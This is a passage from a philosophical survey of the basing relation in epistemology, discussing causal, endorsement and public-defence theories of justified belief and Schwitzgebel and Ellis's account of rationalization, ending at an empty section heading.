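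That reply does not help with reasons people are unaware of. Korcz imagines a bar that shows its customers subliminal messages about its hot pretzels. Many come to believe that the bar sells hot pretzels, and Korcz thinks that those who respond reliably to the messages might even know that it does. But they cannot believe that the messages are good evidence, because they do not know they saw any.

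People may also be mistaken about why they believe something. In another of Korcz's examples, Wiley has read so much about road runners and seen so many pictures of them that he has many images of them in his mind. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. He has learned that a small blur in this desert is probably a road runner, so he concludes that he saw one. Later he wrongly remembers seeing the bird clearly, and he would give that as his reason if asked. Korcz thinks that Wiley's belief is still based on the blur and what he has learned, and that these justify it.

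The examples of children, pretzels and Wiley show at most that people can base a belief on a reason without judging the reason to be good. They leave open whether that judgement is enough when someone does make it. Ezekiel's case is meant to show that the judgement is not enough.

Ezekiel belongs to a religious cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. When Exidor says that Ezekiel's faith in God is good evidence for all his other beliefs, Ezekiel accepts this. It would be absurd to conclude that his beliefs about the weather and his shoe size are now based on his belief in God. Silva and Oliveira call judgements like Ezekiel's "deviant meta-beliefs" because they raise the same difficulty for doxastic theories that deviant causal chains raise for causal theories. In both cases, it is hard to specify the right kind of connection.

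### Korcz's two routes

Korcz concluded that causing a belief can make a reason its basis, but so can the believer's judgement that the reason is good. In a paper of 2000 he developed a theory that allows for both. Roughly, a belief is based on a reason that the person has if and only if either of the following is true:

- The reason causes or sustains the belief through the person's own beliefs, experiences and inferences, and the person has not rejected it.
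- The person judges or is directly aware that the reason is a good one for the belief, this judgement comes from the reason and the belief themselves in a similarly suitable way, and the person makes no contrary judgement.

Wiley's belief meets the first condition. The lawyer's belief meets the second, because following the argument led him to judge that it shows his client's innocence. Ezekiel's belief meets neither, because his judgement comes from what Exidor told him and not from any thought about God and the weather.

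On Korcz's second route, the reason need not cause the belief, but it must help to cause the judgement that it supports the belief. He therefore gives up much less of the causal view than Tolliver does. However, he breaks with reliabilism, because on his account a belief could be based on a good reason, and so be justified, even if an unreliable process produced it.

Critics object that this theory is ad hoc. "Based on" seems to name a single relation, and a theory that joins two unlike conditions with an "or" may merely list the cases its author wanted to include. Korcz anticipated this objection in his 1997 survey, where he said that anyone who proposed such a theory still had to show that it was not "utterly ad hoc".

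A reason can influence a belief directly, or a person can reflect on the reason and see that it supports the belief. On this view, both are ways of taking proper account of what the reason shows. People can evaluate their own beliefs through such reflection, and it would be odd if doing so never affected what those beliefs were based on.

This answer gives the theory a common idea, but it is unlikely to persuade Goldman. He could agree that the lawyer has taken proper account of the argument in deciding what the evidence shows, but deny that the lawyer has taken account of it in deciding what to believe.

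### Endorsing an argument

A more recent account distinguishes two senses of "because". If I say that the kettle is hot because I switched it on, I give a cause, but if I say that it is hot because I can see steam, I give evidence. On this account, "Anna believes she will get an A because her marks are high" uses "because" in the second sense, and means that Anna endorses an argument from her marks to the conclusion that she will get an A. More generally, the account holds that a reason is the basis of someone's belief if and only if it is a premise of an argument that they endorse for that belief.

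On this view, a belief is justified only if the believer personally endorses a good argument for it, and offering one to other people is not enough. Imagine a juror who cites the fingerprints when the others ask why she thinks the defendant is guilty. Privately, she thinks fingerprints prove very little, and his shifty expression is what convinces her. Her belief is unjustified because she endorses the fingerprint argument only in public, and the argument she personally endorses is a bad one.

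People can endorse an argument without having it in mind. Anna already endorses the argument from her marks if she would cite them immediately when asked. But someone who finds a reason only after a long search did not endorse it beforehand, so their belief was not based on it until then. The account can therefore distinguish a reason that a person held all along from one they worked out in reply to a challenge. Once they sincerely accept the new reason, though, their belief is based on it, whatever first led them to look for it.

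The obvious objection is that two people might endorse the same good argument, but only one believes the conclusion because of it, while the other believes it out of desire. Defenders of the account deny that this makes the second person's belief less rational. They argue that if coming from a desire counted against a belief, the belief should become less rational to hold once the person learned where it came from. But someone who learns that a desire caused their belief can look at the evidence again and go on believing as reasonably as before.

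This seems right about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If Barry learns that he expects an A out of hope, his marks are still high. But the discovery could give him grounds to doubt his assessment of the evidence, as the detective had when he learned that his coffee might have been drugged. Someone who believes a conclusion because he wants it to be true may also be too easily satisfied by an argument for it. And if Barry responds by reviewing his marks and basing his conclusion on them, they will begin to sustain his belief, as causal theorists require.

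Defenders also have to reject the conclusion Turri drew from the case of Martin, who thinks two facts are both good evidence of life elsewhere in the universe but is moved by only one. On their view, Martin believes for both reasons if he endorses an argument from each fact. They can grant that only one of the reasons causes his belief but deny that this determines which reasons make it rational.

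### Whether a justified belief needs a good basis

Lehrer, Swain, Tolliver and Korcz all tried to show how the lawyer's belief could be based on his argument. They would not need to show this if a belief could be justified without a good basis. In *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* (2015), Silva argues that philosophers have almost no independent support for the claim that a justified belief must have a good basis.

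He takes a justified belief to be a permissible one and compares beliefs with actions. Suppose that Sam saves a child's life only because the child's survival will make someone else suffer. His motive is vile, but saving the child is still permissible. Many moral theories imply this. W. D. Ross, for example, held that we have duties to keep promises and repair harm, but no duty to do so from a good motive.

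Silva thinks we can treat badly based beliefs the same way. For example, Henry might understand compelling arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuse to accept it until a tarot reader tells him it is true. The usual explanation of what has gone wrong is that Henry's belief is unjustified, but we could instead say that it is justified and that he deserves blame, or at least no praise, for how he came to hold it.

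A person is not to blame if a demon tricks them into relying on bad reasons for a belief despite their best efforts. Silva replies that they still deserve no praise for that particular belief. He compares them to an archer who mistakenly thinks his task is to shoot animals, aims at a passing bird and hits the bullseye.

Henry doesn't know that evolution is true, but this may not show that his belief is unjustified. Silva accepts that knowledge requires a good basis, though he thinks the reason may have nothing to do with justification. Perhaps people know something only if they could not easily have been mistaken, and anyone who trusts tarot cards could easily be mistaken.

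In the abstract of a talk, *On Doxastic Justification and its (Supposed) Basing Requirement*, Silva said more bluntly that a justified belief could rest on tarot readings, irrational bias or coin flips. The argument in his paper shows only that cases like Henry's have another reasonable explanation, and Silva concedes that some theories, such as a simple form of reliabilism, would imply that a good basis is necessary. He objects to philosophers using the requirement against theories that don't already include it. For instance, John Pollock and Joseph Cruz used it against coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. They pointed out that people hardly ever base a belief on how well it fits with all their others, so coherentism would leave us with almost no justified beliefs.

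In *Non-Agential Permissibility in Epistemology*, Luis Oliveira (2015) rejects the comparison with actions because we choose our actions but not our beliefs. People can satisfy a rule about what they must do even if their motive is bad. A standard for beliefs instead describes an ideal, as when we say that a clock ought to strike on the hour, and believing the right thing for the right reason is closer to the ideal than just believing the right thing. Oliveira also thinks it makes no more sense to blame Henry for his belief than to blame a clock for being fast.

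In *Response to Oliveira on Doxastic Justification and the Basing Relation*, Silva (2019) answers that many philosophers think people are responsible for their beliefs even though they do not choose them at will. He adds that Oliveira's talk of ideals does not settle the question, because something good can be part of something less good. For example, it may be good that Henry accepts evolution but less good that he accepts it because of a tarot reading.

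Silva also suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. "Justified" may describe either the state of believing something or the procedure that led to the belief. The two assessments can differ, just as a fair trial can end in the wrong verdict. It is nearly obvious that a justified procedure must respond to good reasons, which would explain why so many philosophers have found the basing requirement obvious. This leaves open whether the resulting state can be justified without such a procedure.

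If Silva is right about this, his disagreement with a causal theorist about Henry is smaller than it looks. Both think that Henry has good evidence, reached his belief badly and lacks knowledge. They disagree about whether to call the belief itself justified.

### If Barry endorses his marks

Suppose Barry now thinks carefully about his marks, sees that they are strong evidence that he will get an A, and would sincerely give them as his reason. His hope still causes the belief, and the marks do not help sustain it. On the endorsement account, he is now as justified as Anna. Silva's argument does not rule out that he was justified even before he thought about the marks.

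Korcz would say that Barry's belief is based on his marks if he thinks they are good evidence because he understands how the teacher grades the course. But if Barry wants an A so much that he would have found any marks encouraging, his judgement comes from his hope and is no better than Ezekiel's.

Philosophers who accept Barry's belief as justified can still criticize him. He would have expected an A even with poor marks, so he deserves no credit for being right, and he may not know that he will get an A. If he says that his marks convinced him, he is mistaken. But these are criticisms of Barry, his habits or his self-knowledge. To say that these faults also make his belief unjustified, the philosophers would have to bring back the requirement that good reasons help produce or sustain the belief.

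They can criticise the belief itself if the university finds an error and Barry's real marks turn out to be low. He can then no longer honestly endorse the argument from high marks, and if he still expects an A, his belief is unjustified on every theory considered here. On the endorsement account it becomes unjustified when he hears the news, whereas on the causal view it was already unjustified while his marks looked excellent, because he was never relying on them.

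## The view that a belief is justified by being defended in public

Causal theorists and their opponents disagree about how reasons justify a belief, but both assume that reasons matter. The reliabilist Hilary Kornblith doubts this. He argues that thinking about our reasons tends to make us more confident without making us more accurate. Some philosophers reply that reasons belong in argument between people rather than in private reflection, and that being justified in a belief depends on being able to defend it to others.

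### Goldman's reliabilism and Kornblith's challenge

Reliabilists had given reasons a smaller role long before Kornblith. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman tried to explain what makes a belief justified without using words like "reason" or "evidence". He first rejected some simple principles. One was that a belief is justified if the person cannot doubt it. During the Watergate affair, someone might have been so dazzled by the presidency that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon's honesty, but his trust in Nixon would not have been justified. Another principle was that a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. Goldman imagined Nelson, who believes a very complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Nelson could not have been wrong, because mathematical truths cannot be false, but his belief is not justified.

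Goldman noticed that these principles all left out why the person holds the belief. A critic can refute any such principle by describing a belief that satisfies it but comes from a faulty process. He concluded that a theory of justification must include a requirement about what causes a belief, including what sustains it as well as what first produced it. He did not assume that a person with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even that they have one.

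Someone could accept this about eyesight and still think that reflecting on our reasons improves our beliefs. Ernest Sosa, for example, distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires awareness of one's own reliability. He considers reflective knowledge better. In his 2012 book *On Reflection*, Kornblith objects that checking a belief helps only if the check is itself reliable. He reads psychological research as showing that it isn't, because our biases work unconsciously and introspection can't detect them. Gascón quotes an earlier book in which Kornblith wrote that relying on introspection "merely instills a false sense of confidence in an already misguided agent".

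Kornblith (2019), in *Our Rational Nature*, also argues that conscious reasoning is only a small part of what makes a decision rational. He describes walking across campus while deciding what to teach in his next graduate seminar. Three topics come to mind, and he rejects one because a colleague taught it last term. He could have taught many other topics, some of them very bad choices, so it can't be a coincidence that the three he thought of were serious contenders. Something he was unaware of gave him a good shortlist, and his choice was rational partly because of it.

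Kornblith adds that an argument available to someone, however sound, is irrelevant to their rationality unless they believe its conclusion on the basis of that argument. He would therefore give Barry no credit for the case Barry could make from his marks.

### Examining the evidence instead of oneself

Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies to Kornblith without disputing the psychology. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that reflection is valuable only if it is reliable. He finds two arguments in Kornblith's work, one about introspection and one about whether reflection changes our minds for the better.

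According to the argument about introspection, reflection is reliable only if people can tell which reasons their beliefs rest on. Ambardekar answers with a story about two detectives who both believe that a butler committed a murder, though neither can tell why he believes it. The bad detective asks whether he has good reasons for his belief. He decides that he has enough circumstantial evidence, but he actually holds the belief because he hates people of the butler's race. The good detective asks instead whether the butler did it. He goes through the evidence again, realises that the butler's employer planted some of it, and concludes that the employer is the murderer. He has corrected his belief without finding out why he held it.

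The example of the good detective shows that this can happen, but not how often. Prejudice could distort a fresh look at the evidence just as it distorted the bad detective's look at himself. Kornblith's other argument is that people who reconsider their beliefs rarely change them and may become more dogmatic. Ambardekar is willing to grant this about people reflecting alone, but denies that it extends to people reflecting together. Others disagree with us more often than we disagree with ourselves, and experiments suggest that people are better at finding faults in others' arguments than in their own.

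Ambardekar concludes only that Kornblith's evidence against solitary reflection is not evidence against discussion. He does not claim that reflecting together is reliable overall. He acknowledges that discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme, and that it is likely to mislead people whose social circle filters out contrary evidence.

A reliabilist could accept all of this. Discussion might be one more process that tends to produce true beliefs, and each belief's justification would still depend on the process that produced it. Gascón and Leite make the stronger claim that defending a belief is part of what justification is.

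### Reasons as commitments

Gascón accepts Kornblith's view of introspection, but thinks it raises doubts about reasons only if we assume that reasons are the causes of our beliefs and that they belong in solitary reflection. He rejects both assumptions. He holds that the reasons relevant to justification are considerations a person publicly commits to.

Suppose a councillor tells a meeting that a new bridge is a bad idea because it would cost too much. She has committed herself to treating cost as important when the next project comes up, and to thinking again if her figures turn out to be wrong. She has these commitments even if she first opposed the bridge because it would spoil her view, a motive that commits her to nothing if she never mentions it.

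Gascón takes the idea of commitment from Leite, who criticises what he calls the "Spectatorial Conception" of justification. On this conception, whether a belief is justified is settled before anyone asks for reasons, and a person who gives reasons is only trying to report the facts that settled it. Causal theories usually take this form. Leite thinks Laurence BonJour's former view, that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, also takes this form, because whether beliefs fit together doesn't depend on what the believer says about them.

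Leite argues that when people are asked why they believe something, they usually think about what supports the belief rather than about their own psychology. If someone replied, "To the best of my knowledge, my reasons are these", we would usually tell him to decide what he is willing to rest his claim on, rather than to investigate his mind more thoroughly.

Leite also thinks the Spectatorial Conception makes it too easy to escape criticism. Suppose a critic shows that someone's stated reason is worthless. If the person was only reporting what caused his belief, he could answer that the report may have been mistaken and that his belief may rest on something better. In Leite's view, someone who has sincerely given a reason cannot give this answer, and has to give up the belief or find a better reason.

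Leite's central argument starts from a statement he considers incoherent: "My belief is based on this reason, but I don't base it on this reason, because the reason is a bad one." On the Spectatorial Conception, the statement should sometimes make sense, since a person could discover what their belief is based on and reject it as a reason without changing the basis. Leite concludes that the conception leaves out the person, because if my deliberation never directly determines the basis of my beliefs, I am no more answerable for that basis than for my heart rate. It would not help if deliberation reliably caused the right changes, since a skilled hypnotist can control what his victims believe without making their beliefs his own.

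A causal theorist can reply that the strange statement describes a familiar situation. A man may learn that prejudice sustains his low opinion of a neighbour, reject the prejudice, and still hold the low opinion. "Based on" then describes what sustains the opinion, and "I don't base it on" expresses his refusal to defend it by appealing to the prejudice. Leite would say that the man's rationality has failed him, which seems right, but a causal theorist can also say this.

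Leite thinks that for an ordinary adult, being justified in a belief is the same as being able to justify it. He compares a successful defence to achieving checkmate rather than to announcing that one has already won. On this view, a belief can be justified before its holder has defended it, and even before it has any particular basis. Leite believes that he lives in the United States and knows many things that support this, but he doubts that he holds the belief for any specific reasons. He is still justified, because he could defend it with what he knows.

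Leite thinks that people must do more than state a reason to make it theirs. They must endorse it and be committed to responding if it turns out to be inadequate, and these attitudes must help explain what they believe and do. Someone who rationalizes may sincerely offer a reason, but it is not his reason, because it does not explain his belief. Gascón cites Leite in support of his own view but separates reasons from causes more sharply.

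### What giving reasons is for

Gascón also draws support from the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that human reason evolved to solve problems between people, not to improve solitary thought. They say its two functions are to produce justifications, which help people coordinate, and arguments, which help people communicate with those who would not simply take their word.

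Mercier and Sperber accept that people mostly find their reasons after reaching their conclusions. This is what we should expect if people use reasons mainly to explain and defend themselves, though it would be a serious defect if reason were meant to guide individuals to the truth. Listeners are equally important in the theory. As Ambardekar describes it, they ask questions and push back, so speakers, though still biased towards their own side, have to find arguments that will satisfy them. People who reason alone are rehearsing for such discussions.

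Reasons found after one decision can also influence the next. Mercier and Sperber observe that people with weak or conflicting intuitions tend to choose whatever they can most easily justify. Gascón adds that this will often be the option that fits the reasons they have already given in public. The councillor who said she opposed the bridge because of its cost, when cost had nothing to do with it, may later vote against a stadium because it is expensive.

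However, a theory of what reasoning is for does not show what makes a belief justified. An ability that evolved to persuade people could be very good at defending false beliefs. Vigilant listeners limit this only if they notice the faults in an argument. A speaker needs arguments that persuade a particular audience, and that audience may not object to mistakes it shares.

MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, reaches a similar conclusion about the purpose of reasons by asking why we need the concept of belief at all. Many philosophers explain rational action using credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. MacFarlane imagines Sam, whose lunch is on the other side of a narrow board. Sam's credence that he can cross without falling is 0.99. Getting lunch is worth 1 to him, going without it is worth −1, falling into a shallow ditch is also worth −1, and falling into a deep chasm is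 worth −1,000. The expected value of crossing is each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, added together:

- Over the ditch: (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −1) = 0.98
- Over the chasm: (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −1,000) = −9.01

Staying put is worth −1, so Sam should cross the ditch but not the chasm. He believes in both cases that he would get across, so the difference is explained by his credence and how bad the fall would be, not by his belief.

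MacFarlane suggests that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as a fact that one could offer or accept as a reason. People need such facts because they cannot compare all their degrees of confidence with one another. Members of a hiring committee, for example, may disagree about a candidate's strengths and about what makes a good colleague, but still agree to hire her because she is the most highly rated teacher. MacFarlane compares this to turning a painting into a grid of coloured pixels, which loses detail but makes the image easier to transmit accurately.

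MacFarlane came to appreciate the social role of reasons when PayPal's software blocked one of his payments and an employee could not tell him why. He had no grounds for thinking that the software would have been more accurate if it had used reasons. Its programmers could have made it produce a reason after each decision, but the reason would have been a rationalization with no effect on the decision. But without a reason, he could not work out how to get the payment approved. He concludes that the missing reason was a social problem and not a failure of accuracy.

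This explains why people might want to exchange reasons that did not produce their beliefs. But it doesn't help show that such reasons justify the beliefs. If the software is just as accurate without reasons, a reliabilist can say that it has everything that matters to justification. Someone could accept MacFarlane's whole account of what reasons are for and still agree with Kornblith that reasons are not what justifies a belief.

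### Jim and the job applicant

In a 2015 paper that Gascón discusses, Kornblith anticipated the reply that reasons need not be causes and answered it with an example. Jim is on a university hiring committee. Some of his colleagues favour a woman with strong credentials, but Jim has put her file in the reject pile. When they ask why, he cites several features of her record. They point out that, in many studies, people rated women lower than men with the same credentials.

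The studies suggest that the features Jim cited may not be his actual reasons. But if reasons have nothing to do with causes, Jim can say that the causes of his belief are irrelevant and that he can't be wrong about his reasons, because they are the ones he gave. Kornblith finds this "extremely implausible".

Gascón answers that Jim may call these his actual reasons, but that this does not make them good ones. If a feature of one applicant's record is a good reason to reject her, it must count equally against every similar applicant. Gender is not relevant to how good an applicant is, so if Jim finds more or stronger objections to women than to similar men, his reasons are incoherent. Gascón thinks Jim should trust his reasons less and check whether they are consistent with his past decisions and the reasons he gave for them. Jim need not ignore every criticism of every woman who applies.

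Suppose Jim's main objection is that the woman has published only two articles. He looks through the other files and finds that he has shortlisted a man with two articles and an otherwise similar record. He now has to reject the man, reconsider the woman or point to a relevant difference between them. He can do any of these without knowing what caused his original judgement, which may have been her gender or his tiredness when he read her file.

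This check may make causes relevant again. The studies matter to Jim because they suggest that something irrelevant influenced him. Comparing his verdicts on a man and a woman with similar records is also close to McCain's test for a cause, in which we change one factor and hold the others fixed. If the verdicts differ, Jim has some evidence that gender affected them.

Gascón can accept this. Evidence about what caused a judgement can be a reason to distrust it even when those causes are not the person's reasons, as with the detective whose coffee may have been drugged. Jim's objection is bad because he applies it unequally, and it would be just as bad if the cause were something other than gender.

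The case is more of a problem if Jim is consistent. Suppose two articles really are too few for this post, and Jim has rejected every man with so few. The woman's record is then a good reason to reject her. But Jim put her file in the reject pile as soon as he saw her name, and would have done so even if she had published twenty articles. If she is the first woman whose application he has judged, comparing her with past applicants will reveal nothing wrong.

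The causal theorist can say that Jim's belief is unjustified because of how he reached it. Leite can also call it unjustified, since the number of articles does not explain the belief. Gascón seems to have no grounds for doing so, because Jim has given a good reason and applies it to everyone. To find the fault, his colleagues would have to ask what he would have concluded if her record had been better, which is a question about what his belief depends on.

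Prejudice could also affect which standard Jim chooses. If he notices that the woman teaches brilliantly but publishes little, he may decide to judge candidates by their publications, and then apply this standard to every file. Gascón's check might catch this if Jim praised good teaching in earlier searches. But if he has never taken a position on the question, the new standard doesn't contradict any earlier commitment.

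The committee can make a good decision without settling whether Jim is justified, because his colleagues can read the woman's file and judge for themselves whether two articles are too few. Gascón's account fits this task well, but it is harder to reconcile with the thought that Jim, who would have rejected her whatever she had published, is not justified in believing that she is unsuitable.

### Eddington's observation and belief in an afterlife

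Gascón also argues directly against identifying reasons with causes. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed that the sun's gravity bends light. This gave Einstein a good reason to believe his theory of relativity, but he had already come up with it, so the observation cannot have caused him to. Gascón concludes that if reasons are causes, the observation should not count as a reason for Einstein.

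This objection works only against the view that reasons must be what first produced a belief. Most causal theorists also count reasons that sustain a belief, as Goldman did in 1979. If the observation helped keep Einstein convinced, his belief could come to be based partly on it. If he was already so certain that it had no effect on him, a causal theorist can still call it excellent evidence for the theory and a reason Einstein had. They would deny only that he believed the theory because of it, which seems correct.

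A similar answer applies to Gascón's argument about giving up reasons. He points out that people who discover that a reason is faulty should stop treating it as a reason, but they cannot change what caused their belief in the past. A sustaining cause, however, acts in the present and can change, as it did for the believer who saw that her argument about Neruda was invalid. Gascón's notion of commitment explains why she ought to stop relying on that argument, which a list of causes would not. But causal theorists don't have to appeal to causes alone, and can say that she ought to drop the argument because it is invalid.

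Gascón's other example is his own belief that there is no afterlife. He thinks an important part of the explanation is that he grew up at the end of the twentieth century and went to university at the start of the twenty-first, among people who considered such religious ideas out of date. He also thinks he has very good reasons for the belief that have nothing to do with his upbringing. He argues that if reasons were causes, his actual reasons would have to include these facts about his background, and debates on any subject could turn into personal attacks.

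But causal theorists claim only that the reasons for which someone believes something are among the causes of the belief. They already have to rule out some causes as reasons, such as brain lesions and spilled tea, so they can treat Gascón's upbringing as part of the explanation of his belief without treating it as one of his reasons.

Causal theorists would still want to know whether the believer's arguments help sustain his belief. His upbringing may have led him to arguments that now convince him, in which case his belief rests on them. Or he may have absorbed the belief from the people around him, kept it for that reason alone, and found the arguments later for use in debates. Gascón thinks the reasons are equally good in both cases. They do support the conclusion equally well, but a causal theorist would say that they justify him in believing it only in the first case.

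### Justified people who cannot argue

Requiring people to be able to defend a belief before they count as justified in holding it may exclude too many people. The epistemologist Robert Audi compares justified belief to good character, which a small child can have without being able to defend it against attack. Alston had a similar worry about beliefs based on perception.

Leite replies that the requirement is less demanding than it sounds. A person only needs to be able to defend the belief given enough time and without undue stress, just as a fast runner with a hurt toe is still a fast runner. They don't need to be articulate either. An expert mechanic who is bad at explaining himself can defend his belief that the fuel pump is faulty by tapping something with a screwdriver and saying "Listen to that".

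Leite also thinks that an ordinary belief can be adequately defended by saying "I see that it is so", or even "There is no reason to doubt it", provided there is no known reason for doubt that the speaker cannot answer. Forgotten evidence is therefore less of a problem for Leite than for causal theorists. Someone who can't remember how they learned the date of the Battle of Hastings can say that it is common knowledge and that nobody disputes it. These reasons may need defending in turn, but Leite sees no vicious regress, because being able to defend each belief does not require defending them all at once.

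A harder case is a woman who reads her brother's anger from his face but says she knew it from a curt remark. Suppose a friend explains that the remark was a joke. The woman can still defend her belief if she then points to her brother's expression, or agrees when the friend mentions it. But if she insists that she learned nothing from his face, and has no other reason to offer, Leite would say that his expression affected her but was not her reason, so it cannot justify her belief. A reliabilist would say that she is justified whatever she says about it, because she is good at reading her brother. The reliabilist's answer seems better if we want to know whether to trust her about his mood, while Leite's seems better if she is insisting that her friend should agree with her.

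Leite accepts that very young children and animals are not justified in his sense, but he thinks their beliefs are not unjustified either, because such terms don't apply to them. His eighteen-month-old son mistakenly believed that the aeroplanes overhead were geese, but the boy had not failed in an obligation to find better evidence. Leite has no objection to using "justified" in another sense for a dog that responds to good evidence, but a dog cannot be entitled to tell us how things are and to expect us to take its word.

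Kornblith could reply that this other sense is the more important one. Adults, like dogs, form most of their beliefs about their surroundings automatically, and we rely on those beliefs because they are usually right. On this view, being able to defend a belief is a further skill, which matters when people have to persuade one another. MacFarlane's view of dogs is more extreme than Leite's. He thinks there is no real basis for saying that a dog believes anything, since dogs do not give or ask for reasons, though a dog may have degrees of confidence and act rationally on them.

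### Skilled debaters with bad beliefs

The opposite worry is that a clever speaker could justify almost anything, which would follow if justifying a belief meant convincing an audience. Leite attributes such a view to Richard Rorty, who once claimed that a person is justified if he can convince the people he is talking to. David Annis proposed a similar view in which the audience is a group of relevant experts.

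Leite rejects both versions because listeners may be stubborn or confused, and a speaker may be "silver-tongued but benighted". In his view, a defence succeeds only if the reasons support the belief, given how the world is, and the speaker can answer objections that have some force. A lawyer who wins over a jury with a fallacy has not justified her claim, while a scientist with a good argument may have justified his even if his colleagues ignore it.

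This answer makes justification less public than it first appeared, because facts outside the conversation settle whether the reasons are good, as they do for Goldman. Leite can accept this, since he objects only to the idea that a person's justification is wholly settled before they do any reasoning. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, even if the loser disagrees, but a player still has to reach that position by playing.

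Gascón says less about what makes a defence successful. He asks whether it makes sense to call someone justified because of reasons we would not reasonably accept. If "we" means whoever is present, a committee that shared Jim's prejudice could make his belief justified by agreeing with him. If it means well-informed people who reason carefully, Gascón's standard is close to Leite's.

Requiring good reasons doesn't rule out a skilled debater who gives good reasons but doesn't rely on them. Barry can argue from his marks as well as Anna can, and his marks do support his conclusion. Leite answers that a person must also be sincere and must not already hold the belief for bad reasons or out of wishful thinking. He says the origin of a belief is "only negatively relevant" in such cases, meaning that a bad cause can disqualify a belief but a good cause isn't needed to justify it. So Barry isn't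 justified, however well he argues, as long as he expects an A only because he hopes for one.

Gascón does not require a belief's stated reasons to cause it. On his account, once Barry publicly cites his marks, they are his reason for expecting an A and he has to answer for them, even if only hope keeps him expecting it. A causal theorist would point out that Barry's friends cannot tell from the quality of his argument whether he relies on his marks or his hope.

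## The argument that reasons which did not cause a belief shield it from criticism

Barry's friends can't tell from his argument whether he relies on his marks or his hope, and on Gascón's account they don't need to know. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that the difference matters a great deal, because someone who defends a belief with reasons that don't sustain it hides its real basis, so neither other people nor the believer can criticise that basis.

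### How Dana's wish affects her reasoning

Their main example is Dana, who keeps the $20 bill that a newspaper seller gave her by mistake instead of a $1 bill. Her wish for the money first makes her favour the conclusion that she may keep it, and then makes her accept poor arguments for that conclusion. She thinks anyone who can't hand out correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, but she doesn't ask why a careless seller deserves to lose $19. She doesn't mention her wish for the money in any of her arguments.

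Dana isn't lying, since Schwitzgebel and Ellis count someone as rationalizing only if she accepts, at least weakly and for a while, that her reasons support her belief. The distorting factor also need not be selfish. Mitchell, a graduate student, loathes Kant's writing style and doesn't fully understand the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He adopts the first harsh commentary he finds and uses it to reject Kant's arguments. He would happily swap it for another harsh one, but he never considers a more charitable one.

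Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for rationalization, both of which ask what would have happened if something had been different:

- **Test A:** If the person had not had these reasons available, would she have stayed about as confident, either by offering other reasons or by giving up the attempt to justify her belief?
- **Test B:** If she had not preferred this conclusion, would she have thought these reasons too weak to justify her confidence?

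Dana would have thought of another complaint if the seller's papers had never been wet. She also would not have accepted the same excuses from a stranger she had watched keep the money.

Tests A and B give different results for Barry. He would have expected an A even with poor marks, so the answer to Test A is yes. But without his hope he would presumably still think high marks are good evidence of a high grade, so the answer to Test B is no. His belief doesn't depend on the reason he gives, but his standards for judging that reason may be sound.

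The tests are meant to help diagnose rationalization, not define it. A person can rationalize even if the answer to Test A is no, because someone who badly wants to reach a conclusion may still have to abandon it if she can't find a halfway plausible argument. The answer to Test B can also be no after a thoroughly biased search that happens to turn up reasons that would satisfy an impartial judge. So Barry may still be rationalizing if his hope guided his search for reasons.

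Rationalization also comes in degrees. Miguel would lean slightly towards a claim on the evidence alone, but he believes it with moderate confidence because he wants it to be true. Schwitzgebel and Ellis see no sharp distinction between his case and Dana's. They add that small distortions can accumulate. A long philosophical argument requires many judgements about which cases are alike, which objections are serious and whose opinion deserves weight. A slight bias in each can lead to a very different conclusion.

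A rationalized belief can also support honest reasoning later. Dana sees Julio keep extra change from a café. She remembers deciding that it was all right to keep the newspaper seller's money, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that Julio may keep the change. This time no wish distorts her inference, and the reason she would give is what convinces her, but she has that reason only because she once wanted $20.

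### The four costs

The first problem is overconfidence. Someone who searches for and assesses evidence in a biased way may believe something the evidence counts against. Perhaps more often, the evidence supports her conclusion, but she becomes surer of it than she should be. This can do serious harm if she is deciding whether to convict a defendant.

The second is that rationalization blocks criticism by other people. Schwitzgebel and Ellis value conversations in which people offer the considerations that actually sustain their beliefs, so that others can examine them. In a reply to the psychologist Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), they describe three ways to change someone's mind in such a conversation: showing that the conclusion is false or unsupported, that the reason is false or unsupported, or that the reason doesn't support the conclusion.

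Suppose a friend thinks Dana should return the money. If Dana's belief rested on last week's wet newspapers, the friend might change her mind by pointing out that the newspapers were dry, or that a wet newspaper doesn't entitle anyone to $19. But since her belief rests on her wish, she can concede both points and instead say that everyone keeps incorrect change. The friend can still argue directly that keeping the money is wrong, though Dana will judge that argument with the same bias.

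A friend who knows about the wish can say that wanting the money is no evidence that Dana may keep it, and ask what Dana would think of a stranger who did the same. Dana may still not change her mind, but they would at least be discussing what sustains her belief.

Knowing the real basis for a belief also helps a critic who has no opinion about whether the belief is true. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a critic who doesn't know whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, but does know that a man on television saying so is not a good reason to believe it. If someone believes it because of the man on television but cites only interest rates, the critic has no chance to correct the believer.

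The third problem is that rationalization blocks self-criticism in the same way. Dana might go over her reasons that evening and decide that the remark about wet newspapers was silly. This probably won't change her mind about the money, because her belief never depended on the reasons she is examining.

The fourth harm is to listeners. In a blog post that preceded their paper, Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that if a consideration persuades someone as capable and well informed as I am, that is some evidence that it should persuade me. For example, suppose a doctor tells a colleague that she opposes a new drug because of its side effects, when her real reason is a grudge against the manufacturer. The colleague may take the side effects more seriously because they seem to have persuaded a sensible doctor.

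A commenter on the post objected that listeners often see through a rationalization. If a man says it was all right to hit someone who "needed to be taught a lesson", few people will be misled about his reasons or about when violence is justified. This is true of crude cases, but the doctor's colleague has no such sign of a rationalization.

The published paper describes a different social harm, which arises when people do suspect one another of rationalizing. People tend to notice more rationalization in others than in themselves. For example, Sara might think Camila is rationalizing and trust her less. When Sara learns that Camila thinks the same of her, she trusts Camila even less. Camila notices and becomes more distrustful too. Both may end up dismissing someone they could have learned from.

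### Three defences of rationalization

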